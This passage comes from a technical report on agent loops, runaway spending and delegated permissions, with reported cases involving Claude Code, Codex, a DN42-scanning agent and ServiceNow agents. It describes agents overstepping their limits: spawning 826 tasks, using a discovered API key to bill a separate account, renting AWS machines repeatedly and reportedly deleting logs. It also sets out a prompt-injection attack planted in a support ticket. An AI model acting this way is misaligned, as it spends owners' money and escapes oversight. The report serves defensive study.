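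Some developers have used this reset on purpose. Inkeep's *Nested Claude Code*, a skill written when subagents could not start their own, recommends launching a full session whenever a child needs subagents. Its standard command gives the child up to 75 turns and lets it act without asking for permission.

Claude Code marks the programs it starts by setting the environment variable CLAUDECODE to 1 for them. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists a guard, added on 13 February, against launching Claude Code inside another Claude Code session. Five days later, Anthropic exempted maintenance commands such as "claude doctor", which the guard had also blocked.

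The guard also broke legitimate hooks. In *Unset Claudecode Nested Cli*, a developer describes three hooks that called Claude to review code, write changelogs and extract notes. All three failed without an error message because the new sessions inherited the marker variable, which blocked them from running. The developer fixed this by clearing the variable before each call, as Inkeep's command does, but this also removes the protection against a loop.

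It is unclear whether the guard would have stopped the startup hook. The post appeared about six weeks after the guard, but the incident may have predated the guard. According to an older copy of *Environment variables*, Claude Code did not set the marker in hooks, so the guard would have missed them, but the developer whose three hooks failed found that Claude Code did set it.

According to the current version of Anthropic's *Environment variables*, Claude Code sets CLAUDECODE in hooks too, along with a newer marker, CLAUDE_CODE_CHILD_SESSION. Anthropic uses the newer marker to keep nested interactive sessions out of the user's history, which implies that nested sessions can now start. Anthropic also notes that on self-hosted runners (an organization's own machines for running sessions), a nested "claude -p" has had its own session ID by default since November.

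Both markers have the value 1 in the original session's hooks and in the hooks of every session below it, so they don't show whether a person or another hook started a session. A hook can instead use its own variable, exiting if it is already set and otherwise setting it before calling Claude. With this check, the startup hook would have launched two extra sessions, and their hooks would have exited immediately.

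### A health check that called an agent

A slower loop crashed a Mac Mini that ran one developer's personal AI services. Trailor's *The thirteen-hour outage and the doorman* describes a server that checked the system every ten minutes and started a Claude agent to investigate when a check failed. Each of the agent's tool calls triggered hooks, two of which could start more Claude processes to review commands or add information to prompts.

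One night, a warning kept appearing and disappearing. The server was supposed to recognize repeated warnings by a hash, a short code made from the list of failed checks. But the list changed slightly each time, so the server treated the same fault as a new one and called another agent. Under the heavy load, each agent reached its time limit and left about fifty processes running. Those processes added to the load, so the next agent was likely to time out too.

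The server launched ten agents in thirteen hours. At fifty leftover processes each, they account for only 500 of the more than 1,400 processes running at the peak. Trailor does not break down the rest, which presumably included ordinary programs and other Claude processes. At the peak, 15 of the machine's 16 GB of memory were in use. A watchdog process, which must regularly report that the system is alive, could no longer run often enough, and the kernel crashed.

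The system already had safeguards. The server checked the load, the investigating agent had a time limit, and the hooks had caps on how many could run at once. Trailor argues that these safeguards failed because they ran inside the system that was breaking down. They also appear to have worked separately, so no single limit covered the agents, the hooks' processes and the leftover processes together.

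#### One gate and an outside stop switch

Trailor replaced the separate checks with a single function, the "doorman", that every part of the system must call before it launches Claude. The function runs five checks in order:

1. The stop switch is off.
2. The process count, processor load and memory use are acceptable.
3. One of five places for running agents is free.
4. The whole system has not launched too many agents recently.
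5. The part of the system making the request has not launched too many.

Up to 20 requests can wait in a queue. The function repeats its checks when a request leaves the queue, because the machine may have become overloaded. An agent receives a signal to stop after 28 minutes, and the system kills it after 30. Without this time limit, five stuck agents could hold all five places forever.

The stop switch is a file, and every hook checks for it before doing anything else. A separate watcher program, which macOS restarts if it fails, counts the user's processes every five seconds. If the count exceeds 1,000, the watcher creates the file, signals the autonomous Claude processes to stop, and kills any that remain after 30 seconds. It reads the process count directly from the kernel, so it can count processes even when no new program can start.

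The file is in the user's home directory because macOS empties the temporary directory on restart, which would have turned the switch off after a crash. When the computer starts, another program turns the switch on if it finds a new crash report.

The watcher runs outside the agents' process tree but on the same machine, so an extreme load could delay it too. Trailor estimates that at most about 250 extra processes could start between two counts. That estimate fits this slow leak better than a loop that keeps doubling the number of processes. If the number doubled every second, it would rise from 1,000 to the Mac's limit of 2,666 processes per user in about a second and a half.

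The server can now start at most two investigations an hour and five a day. The hourly limit might have made no difference that night, since ten launches in thirteen hours averages less than one an hour. The daily limit would have stopped the series after five, leaving about 250 processes instead of 500. Warnings still reach the owner's phone when the server is not allowed to call an agent, but the system now holds back repeats.

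The new investigating agent writes a repair proposal that includes a command to test whether the fault is gone. If the same set of checks fails again within 24 hours, the server updates the existing proposal. This rule would not have caught the original warning, because its hash kept changing, so the launch limits remain necessary.

The safeguards also had bugs. In the first version, the watcher kept a file handle open for every process it launched. It would eventually have run out of handles and been unable to launch anything, while still appearing healthy. The cleanup code checked only whether a process number was in use, so if macOS gave a dead agent's number to another program, the agent's place would never become free. Reviews by three AI systems found twelve such problems. Trailor published the account after the gate had run for two hours, so it doesn't show how the design performs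 in another failure.

### A harness that flooded the process table

Claude Code can also fill a machine with processes without starting another agent. In *Fixing Claude Code's process forking bug*, Kaul describes a Mac that couldn't open a new terminal window or browser tab. Claude Code's terminal was full of errors from failed attempts to run pgrep, a small program that looks up processes.

Claude Code runs pgrep with an option that should list only the children of a given process. Kaul's Mac had an old copy of pgrep, left over from a move to a newer computer, that ignored this option and listed every process on the system. Kaul suspects that Claude Code then ran pgrep again for each process on the list. The user normally had about 542 processes, so if each one led to a lookup that returned another 542, the second round alone would need about 294,000 calls.

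Most of the processes were zombies, which have finished but remain in the system's process table because their parent has not collected their exit status. A zombie uses almost no memory but counts toward the user's process limit. Kaul grouped the zombies by parent and found that nearly all belonged to one Claude Code process. Killing that process brought the count back to normal. Deleting the old pgrep, so that Claude Code used the version supplied with macOS, appears to have removed the cause.

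Before finding the cause, Kaul wrote a small script that runs in place of the "claude" command. It sets a limit of 1,000 processes with "ulimit -u" and then starts the real program. The limit counts everything the user runs, which leaves about 458 processes for Claude Code and its child processes. The terminal and browser keep a higher limit, so they can still start processes when Claude Code cannot. Kaul could therefore open a terminal and investigate during the next explosion.

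A high process count does not show what started the processes. In March 2026, a developer at FutureSearch had to restart a laptop that had frozen with 11,000 processes running, and at first suspected a runaway Claude Code loop. The cause was malware in a new version of litellm, a Python library for calling language models, which a plugin in the code editor Cursor had installed. The malware used a file that Python runs every time it starts. According to an account quoted by Chen (2026), the file launched another copy of Python, which ran the same file again. Fibonar, one of the first people affected, traced this bug in the malware to a missing option, "-S", which tells Python to skip such files.

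### Which limits would have helped

The table compares three limits on the four agent-related incidents. The depth counter is an environment variable that works like Lambda's count.

| Incident | Process limit for the user | Cgroup around the whole tree | Inherited depth counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup hook | Only if very low | Yes, with a memory limit | Yes |
| Health check | Yes, if below the peak | Yes | Very little |
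| Faulty process lookup | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Scientist's script | Yes, if low enough | Yes | Only if the script checks it |

A process limit does little against the startup hook because memory runs out first. At 185 MB each, about 86 sessions would fill the memory of a 16 GB computer. Even Kaul's limit would allow several hundred sessions, unless each one started several other processes. A limit low enough to protect memory could also block ordinary builds.

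In the health-check case, the process limit of 2,666 was nearly twice the peak. Trailor wanted to lower it to 1,000 for the whole account, but a macOS security feature blocked the change. Kaul's method might have worked, since it lowers the limit for one program and its children without changing the system setting. The agents would then have failed to start new processes once the account reached 1,000, although the leftover processes would have kept running until someone killed them.

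A cgroup handles leftover processes better because they stay in the group after their parent exits. If each investigating agent had its own cgroup, the server could kill the whole group at the time limit, and the fifty leftover processes would never accumulate. A separate memory limit on all the groups together would also stop a startup hook that keeps doubling the number of processes before it froze the computer.

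However, macOS has no cgroups, and at least two of these incidents happened on Macs. An owner would have to run the agents in a Linux virtual machine, along with the harness, its hooks and any server that launches agents. If only the agent's shell commands ran in the virtual machine, a startup hook could still fill the Mac's memory.

The depth counter is the simplest defence against a startup hook. A script like Kaul's could refuse to start Claude above depth 3 and otherwise add one to the counter. The hook could then start no more than 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 extra sessions. A program could bypass the check by calling the real Claude Code program directly or by clearing the counter variable, as developers already do with Anthropic's marker.

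The same counter would have missed the health-check loop. The server launched each investigating agent, so each agent's count started again at the server's value. Each agent triggered the next through the load it put on the machine, which does not pass on environment variables. Lambda's loop detection can similarly miss a loop that passes through a service that does not forward the count.

If a hook launches a session after each tool call and each session makes ten calls, a maximum depth of 3 still permits 1,110 extra sessions. A shared pool like Trailor's would let at most five of them run at the same time.

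## Runaway bills from child tasks, scripts and cloud machines

The startup hook's bill stayed near $600 because the computer ran out of memory. Work on a provider's servers has no such ceiling, so the spending continues until a limit or a person stops it. In three incidents between May and July 2026, agents reportedly ran up unexpected bills through child tasks, scripts and rented machines. Where limits existed, they either counted something other than spending or failed to stop it.

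### 826 child tasks from one request

On 10 July, a user working in the code editor VS Code asked Codex to check the interface of one part of a product. According to *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026), Codex created 826 child tasks from this request and switched from GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort to the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol with Ultra, without asking the user about either step. The work spread from the interface to servers, login, usage metering, security audits and release preparation. The incident, which cost an estimated $78,000, became public on 26 September.

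That figure is much less certain than the number of tasks. Cross cites no invoice and does not say how the user paid for Codex. On a subscription, tasks use up an allowance first, so the list price of their tokens can be far higher than the user's bill. The user recovered about 2,550 older threads from the computer, but only their metadata, not the record of what the agents did. Cross writes that the agent deleted most of its own logs, but missing files alone do not show who deleted them. Without those logs, nobody can reconstruct why the agent kept creating tasks.

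Local token counters recorded about 147.9 billion tokens for one group of 104 child tasks, an average of 1.4 billion per task. Each model call processes the whole conversation so far, so an agent with a 200,000-token conversation would need about 7,100 calls to reach that average. At ten seconds per call, that would take almost 20 hours. This is possible, but the total could also be inflated, for example if someone added up running totals and counted the same tokens repeatedly.

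The price depends mainly on how much of the input the provider had already processed and stored. Vaughan's *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off* (2026) lists Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. QVeris' *The Longer You Use Codex, the More You Need to Save Tokens* lists the same prices for GPT-5.5, and $0.50 per million tokens of stored input. The table applies these prices to the group of 104 tasks, treating all tokens as input.

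| Share of stored input | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|
| None | $739,500 |
| 97.9% | About $87,900 |
| All | $73,950 |

The middle row uses a figure from *GPT-5.6*, a forum thread about another Codex failure that July. A user there had described the tokens in local logs as billed, but retracted this because 97.9% of them were stored text that Codex had sent again. If nearly all the input to the 104 tasks was also stored, they would cost about as much at list prices as the $78,000 estimate. The estimate is therefore plausible as the list-price value of the logged tokens, but this does not confirm that anyone paid it.

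Cross blames the lack of a limit on depth or steps. A depth limit might have changed little, because all 826 tasks could have been direct children of the main session. If the user's test version had Codex's April defaults of one layer and six open threads, it could still have run all 826 subagents in about 138 rounds of six, because nothing limited the total. Cross also reports that the user had no spending cap or alert.

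A user's account of a smaller case, *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn*, suggests how a task can grow this way. According to the user, every improvement to a scanning program made the task's previous boundary obsolete. Codex then surveyed every file path again and prepared a new package for verification. After five changes of scope and nine revisions, the run had used most of a weekly allowance and about $700 more while the user slept. The user had authorized the original task but had not expected it to keep expanding.

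### Scripts that billed a different account

The best-documented of the three incidents began with ten Codex sessions analysing a large set of images and videos. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, dev112 (2026) describes telling each session to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions banned the ChatGPT website but did not mention OpenAI's API, which bills per request, separately from a subscription. dev112 had not planned to use the API and was accustomed to Claude Code, which had always asked before spending money.

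One session wrote Python scripts that called the API directly, using the key from a settings file that dev112's application normally reads. The scripts could also switch to Google's Gemini models with a second key from the same file, and both companies charged for the work. While the first requests were still pending, the session wrote the next script.

OpenAI's billing export lists 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, all through one key. The usage dashboard shows a cost of about $453. At the prices above, 56.3 million input tokens and 5.9 million output tokens would cost $458.50, which is close to the dashboard figure. dev112 could not work out Google's share because the live application used the same Gemini key.

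According to dev112, the session hit its subscription limit and then wrote the scripts to continue. But the session may have started using the API before it reached the limit. In the cited parts of the transcript, the first script's code is at the top of the file, which has more than 4,400 lines, and the limit message is at the bottom. A session with no allowance left also cannot call its model to write new code unless it gets more allowance or credits. In either case, the subscription limit could stop the agent but not a script that was already running, because the script's requests were billed through a different key.

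#### Why Codex's log was empty

Codex's request log contained no API calls from that day. A harness can record the model requests it sends and the commands it runs, but a command can start a program that makes requests of its own. Here, Codex ran Python scripts as child processes, not as subagents. The scripts read the key, opened their own connections to OpenAI and received the replies. Codex received only what the scripts printed and codes showing whether they had succeeded.

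To record such calls, an owner needs a log at a point they all pass through. One option is a proxy, a program that relays all network traffic from the agent's environment. Another is the provider's own record of requests for each key. OpenAI offers request logging, but dev112 had not turned it on, and it does not cover past requests. When OpenAI's support staff asked for example request numbers, dev112 had none.

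#### Three limits and an $812 month

Three limits were in place that July, and each counted something different:

- The subscription limit counted Codex use under the plan. API charges do not count toward it.
- A $600 monthly cap applied to automatic recharges of the API balance. The three recharges during the incident came to $329.25, well below the cap.
- A $600 spending limit covered the organization's API charges, with alerts at 80% and 100%. The month still ended at $812.47.

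The spending limit was the only limit that should have stopped the scripts. Without the charges of 19 July, the month would have cost about $359. If most of that $359 was charged earlier in July, a firm limit would have cut the scripts off after roughly $240. dev112 concluded that the limit had worked as a notification.

OpenAI support first confirmed that the company bills calls from local scripts as API usage, separately from a Codex plan. A specialist then closed the case without a refund, and Google gave the same answer. After dev112 published the account, an OpenAI representative apologized and said a team was reviewing the case. Another forum member wrote that "access to a billable credential was effectively treated as authority to incur cost".

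dev112 now tells agents not to use paid services and to stop when they reach a usage limit. That would probably have prevented this incident, but it relies on the agent following the instruction. Keeping keys out of the agent's reach is a stronger protection. Simply starting the agent in another folder of the same project would not be enough, because dev112 later realized that the key had been several folders above the one where the session ran. The owner has to move the keys elsewhere or block the agent from reading them, for example by running it under a separate user account.

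### Five machines to scan a hobby network

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques that connect parts of the internet. In May 2026, an agent working for someone using the name JertLinc asked to join it. The agent's task was to scan the whole network and build an index. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is the main published account of what followed.

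The agent rented five machines from AWS, each with 48 virtual processors and 192 GiB of memory. Together they had 112.5 gigabits per second of network capacity, according to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, a Korean summary of the post. The agent rented them before it had finished writing the code they were supposed to run.

More capacity could not have made a complete scan possible. One of the address blocks, fd00::/8, contains 2^120 addresses, so a full scan at a billion addresses per second would take about 4 × 10^19 years. Anyone scanning DN42 has to start from a list of the addresses in use, and members pointed out that the network already publishes its routing data. Cross (2026) estimates in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job.

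The bill reached $6,531.30 in about 24 hours. Five machines alone cannot explain this, because each would have had to cost $54 an hour, and machines of this size normally rent for a few dollars an hour. Cross attributes most of the bill to repeated deployments through CloudFormation, an AWS service that creates all the machines and other resources described in a template. When a deployment hit errors, the agent submitted the same template again, and each attempt created duplicate machines and load balancers (services that spread traffic across machines). Cross says this explanation came from the operator, but wrongly names Lan Tian as the operator. That error is also a reason for caution about Cross's report of the 826 child tasks.

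The agent also started a subagent to collect opt-out requests in DN42's chat channel. A limit on subagents would have counted this subagent but not the cloud machines, which cost far more. The agent had set up those machines to do the scanning, so they were delegated work too, but neither the harness nor the kernel on the agent's own computer could count them.

DN42 members tried to divert the agent but could not stop it. One sent it to a fake blog filled with random words, and it replied that the page contained no useful feedback. The operator shut the agent down because of the charges. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and the operator asked the DN42 community for donations.

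None of the accounts mentions a spending cap or an approval step for renting machines, and the agent's AWS key let it create large machines repeatedly. The agent told DN42's administrators that its instructions did not allow it to write code directly to the Git repository. This is the only restriction the accounts mention, and it applied to an action that cost nothing.

After stopping the agent, the operator promised to give a new one "only a restricted aws key" and a scanning limit of 100 megabits per second, according to Tutorial of Life (2026). The restricted key is more useful, because AWS would reject a request for a large machine if the key did not permit it, however often the agent tried. The scanning limit would not prevent the agent from renting duplicate machines, which AWS charges for even when they sit idle. A limit on repeated deployments would also have helped by capping the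 number of duplicates.

### Stops, alerts and delays

Some provider limits stop requests, while others only send a warning. OpenAI's *Beyond rate limits* describes a system for Codex and the video generator Sora that checks each request in real time against the user's usage limit and credit balance. Users who exceed the usage limit can continue by spending credits, so the limit stops only users who have no credits. Automatic payments can weaken the limit further. In *Codex using credits and charging undue payments*, a user reports that card charges continued after their credits ran out, until they turned off automatic billing.

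Even a prepaid balance may not be a firm limit. According to *[CRITICAL BILLING BUG] $563.88 debt accrued on a $5 Prepaid Account* (2026), a user running an OpenClaw agent owed $563.88 because OpenAI kept charging after the balance ran out. The user blamed a delay in updating the balance. In *Gemini CLI and absurd bills*, a user of Google's coding agent received emails at 80% and 150% of a $100 alert within a day. The month's bill exceeded $600, including one $394 charge. Both are users' reports of their own bills, so they show how the limits appeared to behave but not what caused the overruns.

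| Limit | What it covers | What happened at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Codex usage limit | Codex use under a subscription | Stops the user, or continues on credits |
| OpenAI organization limit | One organization's API charges | $812.47 against a limit of $600 |
| OpenAI prepaid balance | API use paid for in advance | $563.88 of debt on a $5 balance |
| Google spending alert | Charges to the user's account | Emails, with a bill above $600 on a $100 alert |

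The delay before a provider counts a charge also matters. If an agent spends at a rate *r* and the limit works from figures that are *t* hours old, spending can exceed the limit by about

*r* × *t*.

The DN42 agent spent about $272 an hour. Wiggers reports in *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* that practitioners warn cloud billing runs roughly a day behind such spending. With a 24-hour delay, a $100 alert would have reached the operator after the bill would have passed $6,600 at that rate, which is more than the final total. Wiggers also describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day after attackers stole its access keys. Billing systems with this delay are better suited to mistakes that build up over weeks, such as a forgotten server.

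Even without subagents, an agent can overspend before an alert arrives. In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) describes an accounting agent with no reported subagents that spent about $50,000 in under an hour by retrying a failed correction. At more than $830 a minute, even a five-minute delay would have cost over $4,000. Churchill therefore recommends checking the limit before each paid call and stopping the agent if the call would exceed it. A check in the harness would still have missed dev112's scripts, which never sent their requests through Codex. The provider can check every request that uses a key, whichever program sends it.

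When several programs share an account, a hard stop can shut down more than the one that overspent. If Google had cut off dev112's Gemini key, the live application would have stopped working along with the scripts. Similarly, when a Slurm account reaches its cap, a colleague's jobs can stop too. Giving the agent a separate key with its own hard limit avoids this and lets the owner see which program spent the money.

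Setting the size of a spending cap is hard because normal spending on agents changes quickly. Cross reports that the median OpenAI researcher's use rose from about $162 a day in July 2026 to over $600 by mid-August, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. A daily cap of $500 would have been generous for the median researcher in July but interrupted ordinary work a month later.

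## Permissions that narrow at each handover

A restricted key, like the one the DN42 operator promised to give a new agent, limits what that agent can do. The key protects less if the agent can ask a more powerful agent for help. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that this could happen in Now Assist, a set of AI agents in ServiceNow's software for support tickets and other office work.

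### The ServiceNow finding

According to AppOmni, Costello set up two agents that only an administrator could use. One read and summarized support tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then opened a ticket as an ordinary user who had no access to other people's tickets. In the description, Costello instructed any agent reading the ticket to copy the text of a confidential ticket into this one, and to look for other agents if it could not do this itself.

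When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, that agent recruited the second, which copied the confidential text into the ordinary user's own ticket, where the user could read it. In other tests, Costello got agents to promote a malicious user to administrator and to email the contents of records. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection (instructions planted in text that an agent reads) was enabled throughout.

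The agents found each other because ServiceNow's default settings, which an administrator can change, put agents that share a chat channel on one team and let them discover each other. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behavior. ServiceNow confirmed that it intended the behavior and clarified its documentation.

The first agent had few tools but broad rights, because Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever starts the conversation, in this case the administrator. The first agent's short tool list gave little protection, since the second agent supplied the missing tools.

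Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into using its authority for a person who lacks that authority. The name comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) illustrates the problem with a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler may write to its own statistics file, but if a user names a protected file they can't access as the destination, the compiler should not overwrite it.

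*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents as a mismatch in permissions, where the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who gave it the task is not. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salary, and the agent fetches the list because its own account can read the personnel database. Checking the employee's permissions would prevent this.

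The same check would not have stopped Costello's attack. The user was the administrator, who could read both tickets, and the malicious request came from the text of a ticket. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving a chain of agents. A user asks an agent to summarize invoices, and one message in the inbox contains a request for a payment. The agent passes this request to a finance subagent but omits the rule that the task is read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and no indication that the user asked only for a summary, so it makes the payment.

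### SPKI and the yes-or-no flag

Attenuation would have stopped the payment because the finance subagent would have received only the read access the task required. Engineers worked out ways to pass on part of a permission long before language models could use tools.

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison et al., 1999) describes a certificate that grants a permission directly to a cryptographic key. The key's holder can use the permission and, if the certificate allows it, pass on all or part of it by signing another certificate. In one example, the firewall protecting the US Defense Department's network stores only one rule, which is that the Secretary of Defense may grant access. The Secretary signs certificates for subordinates, who sign certificates for theirs. At the end of the chain, an enlisted soldier gets access through one protocol and cannot pass it on.

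The working group disagreed about how to limit such chains. Some members wanted no limit, because a holder forbidden to delegate can still lend out the key or run a service that signs other people's requests. Others wanted a yes-or-no flag to control whether a holder could delegate. The US Commerce Department could then let a manufacturer declare encryption software exportable without letting it pass on that power. A third group wanted to set a maximum depth as a number.

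The original design used a depth number, but the group chose the flag instead. Nobody could predict the right depth, since a person might need an extra level just to create a temporary key for a laptop. A depth limit also didn't restrict the number of recipients at each level, so it did not tightly control how far a permission could spread. Depth limits on agent trees have the same weakness, because they don't restrict how many subagents each agent can launch.

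The group answered the members who wanted no limit by arguing that people would value their keys too much to lend them, or that hardware would prevent copying. It conceded that a key holder could still sign requests for others, although a lack of network access might make this difficult. These assumptions suit agents poorly, because a subagent is almost always connected to its parent and passes messages as part of its ordinary work.

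### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents a token that any holder can restrict further without contacting the service that issued it.

A macaroon relies on a function called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can produce the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose a storage service keeps data in numbered chunks. It creates a macaroon from a random identifier and a secret key *K*, and two holders then each add a restriction:

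*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "chunks 100 to 500 only")

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "reading only")

The last recipient gets the identifier, both restrictions and *s*₂, but not the earlier codes. When the recipient makes a request with them, the service repeats the calculation from *K*, compares the result with *s*₂ and checks that the request meets both restrictions. The recipient can't remove "reading only" without *s*₁, which nobody can calculate from *s*₂, but can add a restriction by using *s*₂ as the key for the next step.

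Every restriction on a macaroon must hold, so a later one cannot replace an earlier one. If one holder sets an expiry date of 1 May and the next adds 8 May, the macaroon still expires on 1 May. A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that nobody has revoked the permission.

An agent could narrow a macaroon for each subagent in the same way. But anyone who obtains a macaroon can use it within its restrictions, and the parent still has the broader version. A subagent that can read its parent's files may find that version there, as dev112's Codex session found an API key. A service also needs *K* to check a macaroon. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) points out that every additional service that checks macaroons must therefore hold the same key that creates them.

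### Token exchange records the chain without narrowing it

Most web services use OAuth, a standard that gives an application limited access to a person's account. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones et al., 2020) extends it to chains of services. Before calling the next service, a program can trade its token for a new one, which can list the programs involved so far. In the paper's example, a user's request passes through service77 to service16. The new token identifies the user, with service16 as the current actor and service77 as a prior actor.

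The standard requires recipients to ignore prior actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The server that issues a new token may narrow the token's permissions but does not have to, so the fifth agent in a chain can have the same rights as the first. Revoking the original token does not normally revoke the new one.

Even the list of actors can be false. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes an attack reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. A compromised program presents two valid tokens from unrelated delegations, and the server combines them into a properly signed record of a handover that never happened.

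### Drafts for agents

According to Sweeney, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth, gave its OAuth group a new charter in June 2026 that covers agents acting for users, and individuals had submitted several dozen drafts on agent identity or delegation by July. For example, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for keeping and checking the list of actors.

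By September, another IETF working group had adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The document applies existing standards instead of defining a new protocol. Sweeney notes that it leaves the details of delegation to OAuth, so it does not itself narrow permissions at each handover. The proposals that do are drafts by individuals, and none is yet a standard.

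*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them. A holder can sign a child token with equal or narrower permissions without contacting a server. The child token names the child agent's public key, and the child must sign every request with the matching private key, so a stolen token is useless on its own. Any service that trusts the original issuer can check the whole chain of tokens. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), a revision of the earlier draft, takes a similar approach.

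Unlike the SPKI group, Niyikiza wants a numeric depth limit. Each handover adds an agent that decides how to restrict the next one, and a misled agent can choose restrictions that suit an attacker without breaking any rule. A depth limit caps the number of agents whose choices the final service has to trust.

Sweeney instead routes every handover through a central server. The server issues a child token only if the token's permissions are a strict subset of the parent's. Agents never see the user's real passwords or keys, because the server makes each call for them and returns only the response. A session like dev112's could not have copied an API key from such a server into a script.

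| Design | Who narrows the permission | Who can check it | How an owner can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPKI certificates | Any holder allowed to delegate | Anyone with the public keys | Revocation lists, online checks or short lifetimes |
| Macaroons | Any holder | Services with the secret key | Short lifetimes or a required outside check |
| OAuth token exchange | The issuing server, if its policy says so | The service that receives the token | No automatic effect on later tokens |
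| Niyikiza's tokens | Any holder within the depth limit | Anyone who trusts the original issuer | Short lifetimes |
| Sweeney's tokens | A central server | The central server | The server cancels all descendants |

The main choice is whether delegated access should depend on a server. Niyikiza's tokens let agents keep delegating when a server is unreachable, but an owner who discovers a problem has to wait for the tokens to expire. Sweeney's server can cancel a whole tree of delegations at once, but agents cannot use their delegated access while it is down.

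### Bounded Agents and forbidden combinations

Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read confidential files and send email can send those files to a stranger. Attenuation does not help if the agent needs both permissions for its task. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore adds rules against certain combinations to the permissions that pass down a chain.

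Muruaga defines a scope as *S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*). *R* is the set of resources an agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle and *X* the pairs of actions it may not combine in one session. Each agent also has a role, with a scope of its own. At each handover, a program outside the model combines the parent's scope with the child's role through an operation called the meet:

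*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂).

The child gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, along with every ban from either.

Suppose an accountant asks for a summary of overdue invoices. The main agent hands the work to a finance subagent, which starts another subagent to read the files. The table shows the scope each agent receives. "Send" means sending something outside the company.

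| Holder | Resources | Actions | Data classes | Forbidden pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | Invoices, contracts, payroll | Read, write, send, delete | Public, internal, confidential | None |
| Main agent | Invoices, contracts | Read, write, send | Public, internal, confidential | Read and send |
| Finance subagent | Invoices | Read, write | Public, internal | Read and send; read and delete |
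| File reader | Invoices | Read | Public, internal | Read and send; read and delete |

The finance subagent's role also lists payroll files and deletion, but it gets neither because the main agent has neither. For the same reason, the file reader doesn't get the contracts and confidential data listed in its role. That role contains no bans, but both earlier bans still apply to the file reader.

#### Why reach cannot grow

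Muruaga proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows along a chain. Each resource has a risk score between 0 and 1, such as 0.14 for a calendar entry and 0.88 for a production database, and each agent has a limited allowance of risk. If *m*ᵢ is the allowance that agent *i* has left, its reach is

*R*ᵢ ∩ {*r* : risk(*r*) ≤ *m*ᵢ}.

The proof compares an agent with its parent in two steps:

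1. The meet can only remove resources, so every resource in the child's set is also in the parent's.
2. The child's ceiling is no higher than the parent's, and everything the parent has used counts against the child too. The child therefore has no more allowance left than the parent, and the parent can afford any resource that the child can.

The parent can therefore reach every resource the child can. The same argument applies at each handover, so this holds for a chain of any length. However, the proof does not show that reach shrinks. If every role is as broad as its parent's scope, the last agent may be able to reach as much as the first.

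#### Checking what has already happened

Enforcing the forbidden pairs requires a record of past actions. Muruaga places a gateway between the agents and their tools, and the gateway keeps one list of actions for the whole session. Once any agent has read a file, the gateway refuses later send requests from agents that have a ban on reading followed by sending. Siblings do not inherit each other's bans, so a ban protects best if it applies from the first handover.

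A second proof shows that no series of permitted actions can produce a harmful outcome that the bans cover. It assumes that every harmful outcome requires a pair of actions on the list, and that the gateway checks one action at a time. If the gateway checked two simultaneous requests before recording either, it could let one agent read while another sent. The owner can ban a whole sequence of actions to cover theft in several stages, such as reading a file, writing a copy and sending it to a colleague.

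The list covers only one session. In Muruaga's tests, an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded. An agent could escape a ban the same way by launching "claude -p", unless the gateway treated the new session as part of the old one.

#### What the experiments measured

Muruaga first checked the rules against InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 scripted attacks, without running a model. The gateway blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. After Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the data-theft attempts succeeded. Of the 510 attacks that cause harm directly, 60.4% succeeded even with the full list, because a single permitted action was enough.

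A second test used AgentDojo, in which an agent does office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. Muruaga simulated an agent under an attacker's full control by inserting the attacker's tool call after the first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack. Without the gateway, 75% to 100% of attempts to send out data or money succeeded, depending on the kind of attack, and with it none did. The gateway also cut the success rate from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive attacks and from 90.5% to 12.1% for manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries.

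The gateway also compares each action with the declared task, and this check produced most of the reduction in destruction and manipulation. Of the 18 attacks that still succeeded, 14 used the same type of action as the task. For example, if the user asks for a new calendar event and the attacker also creates one, this check cannot distinguish them. The other four succeeded because Muruaga had not banned the combination of reading and deleting.

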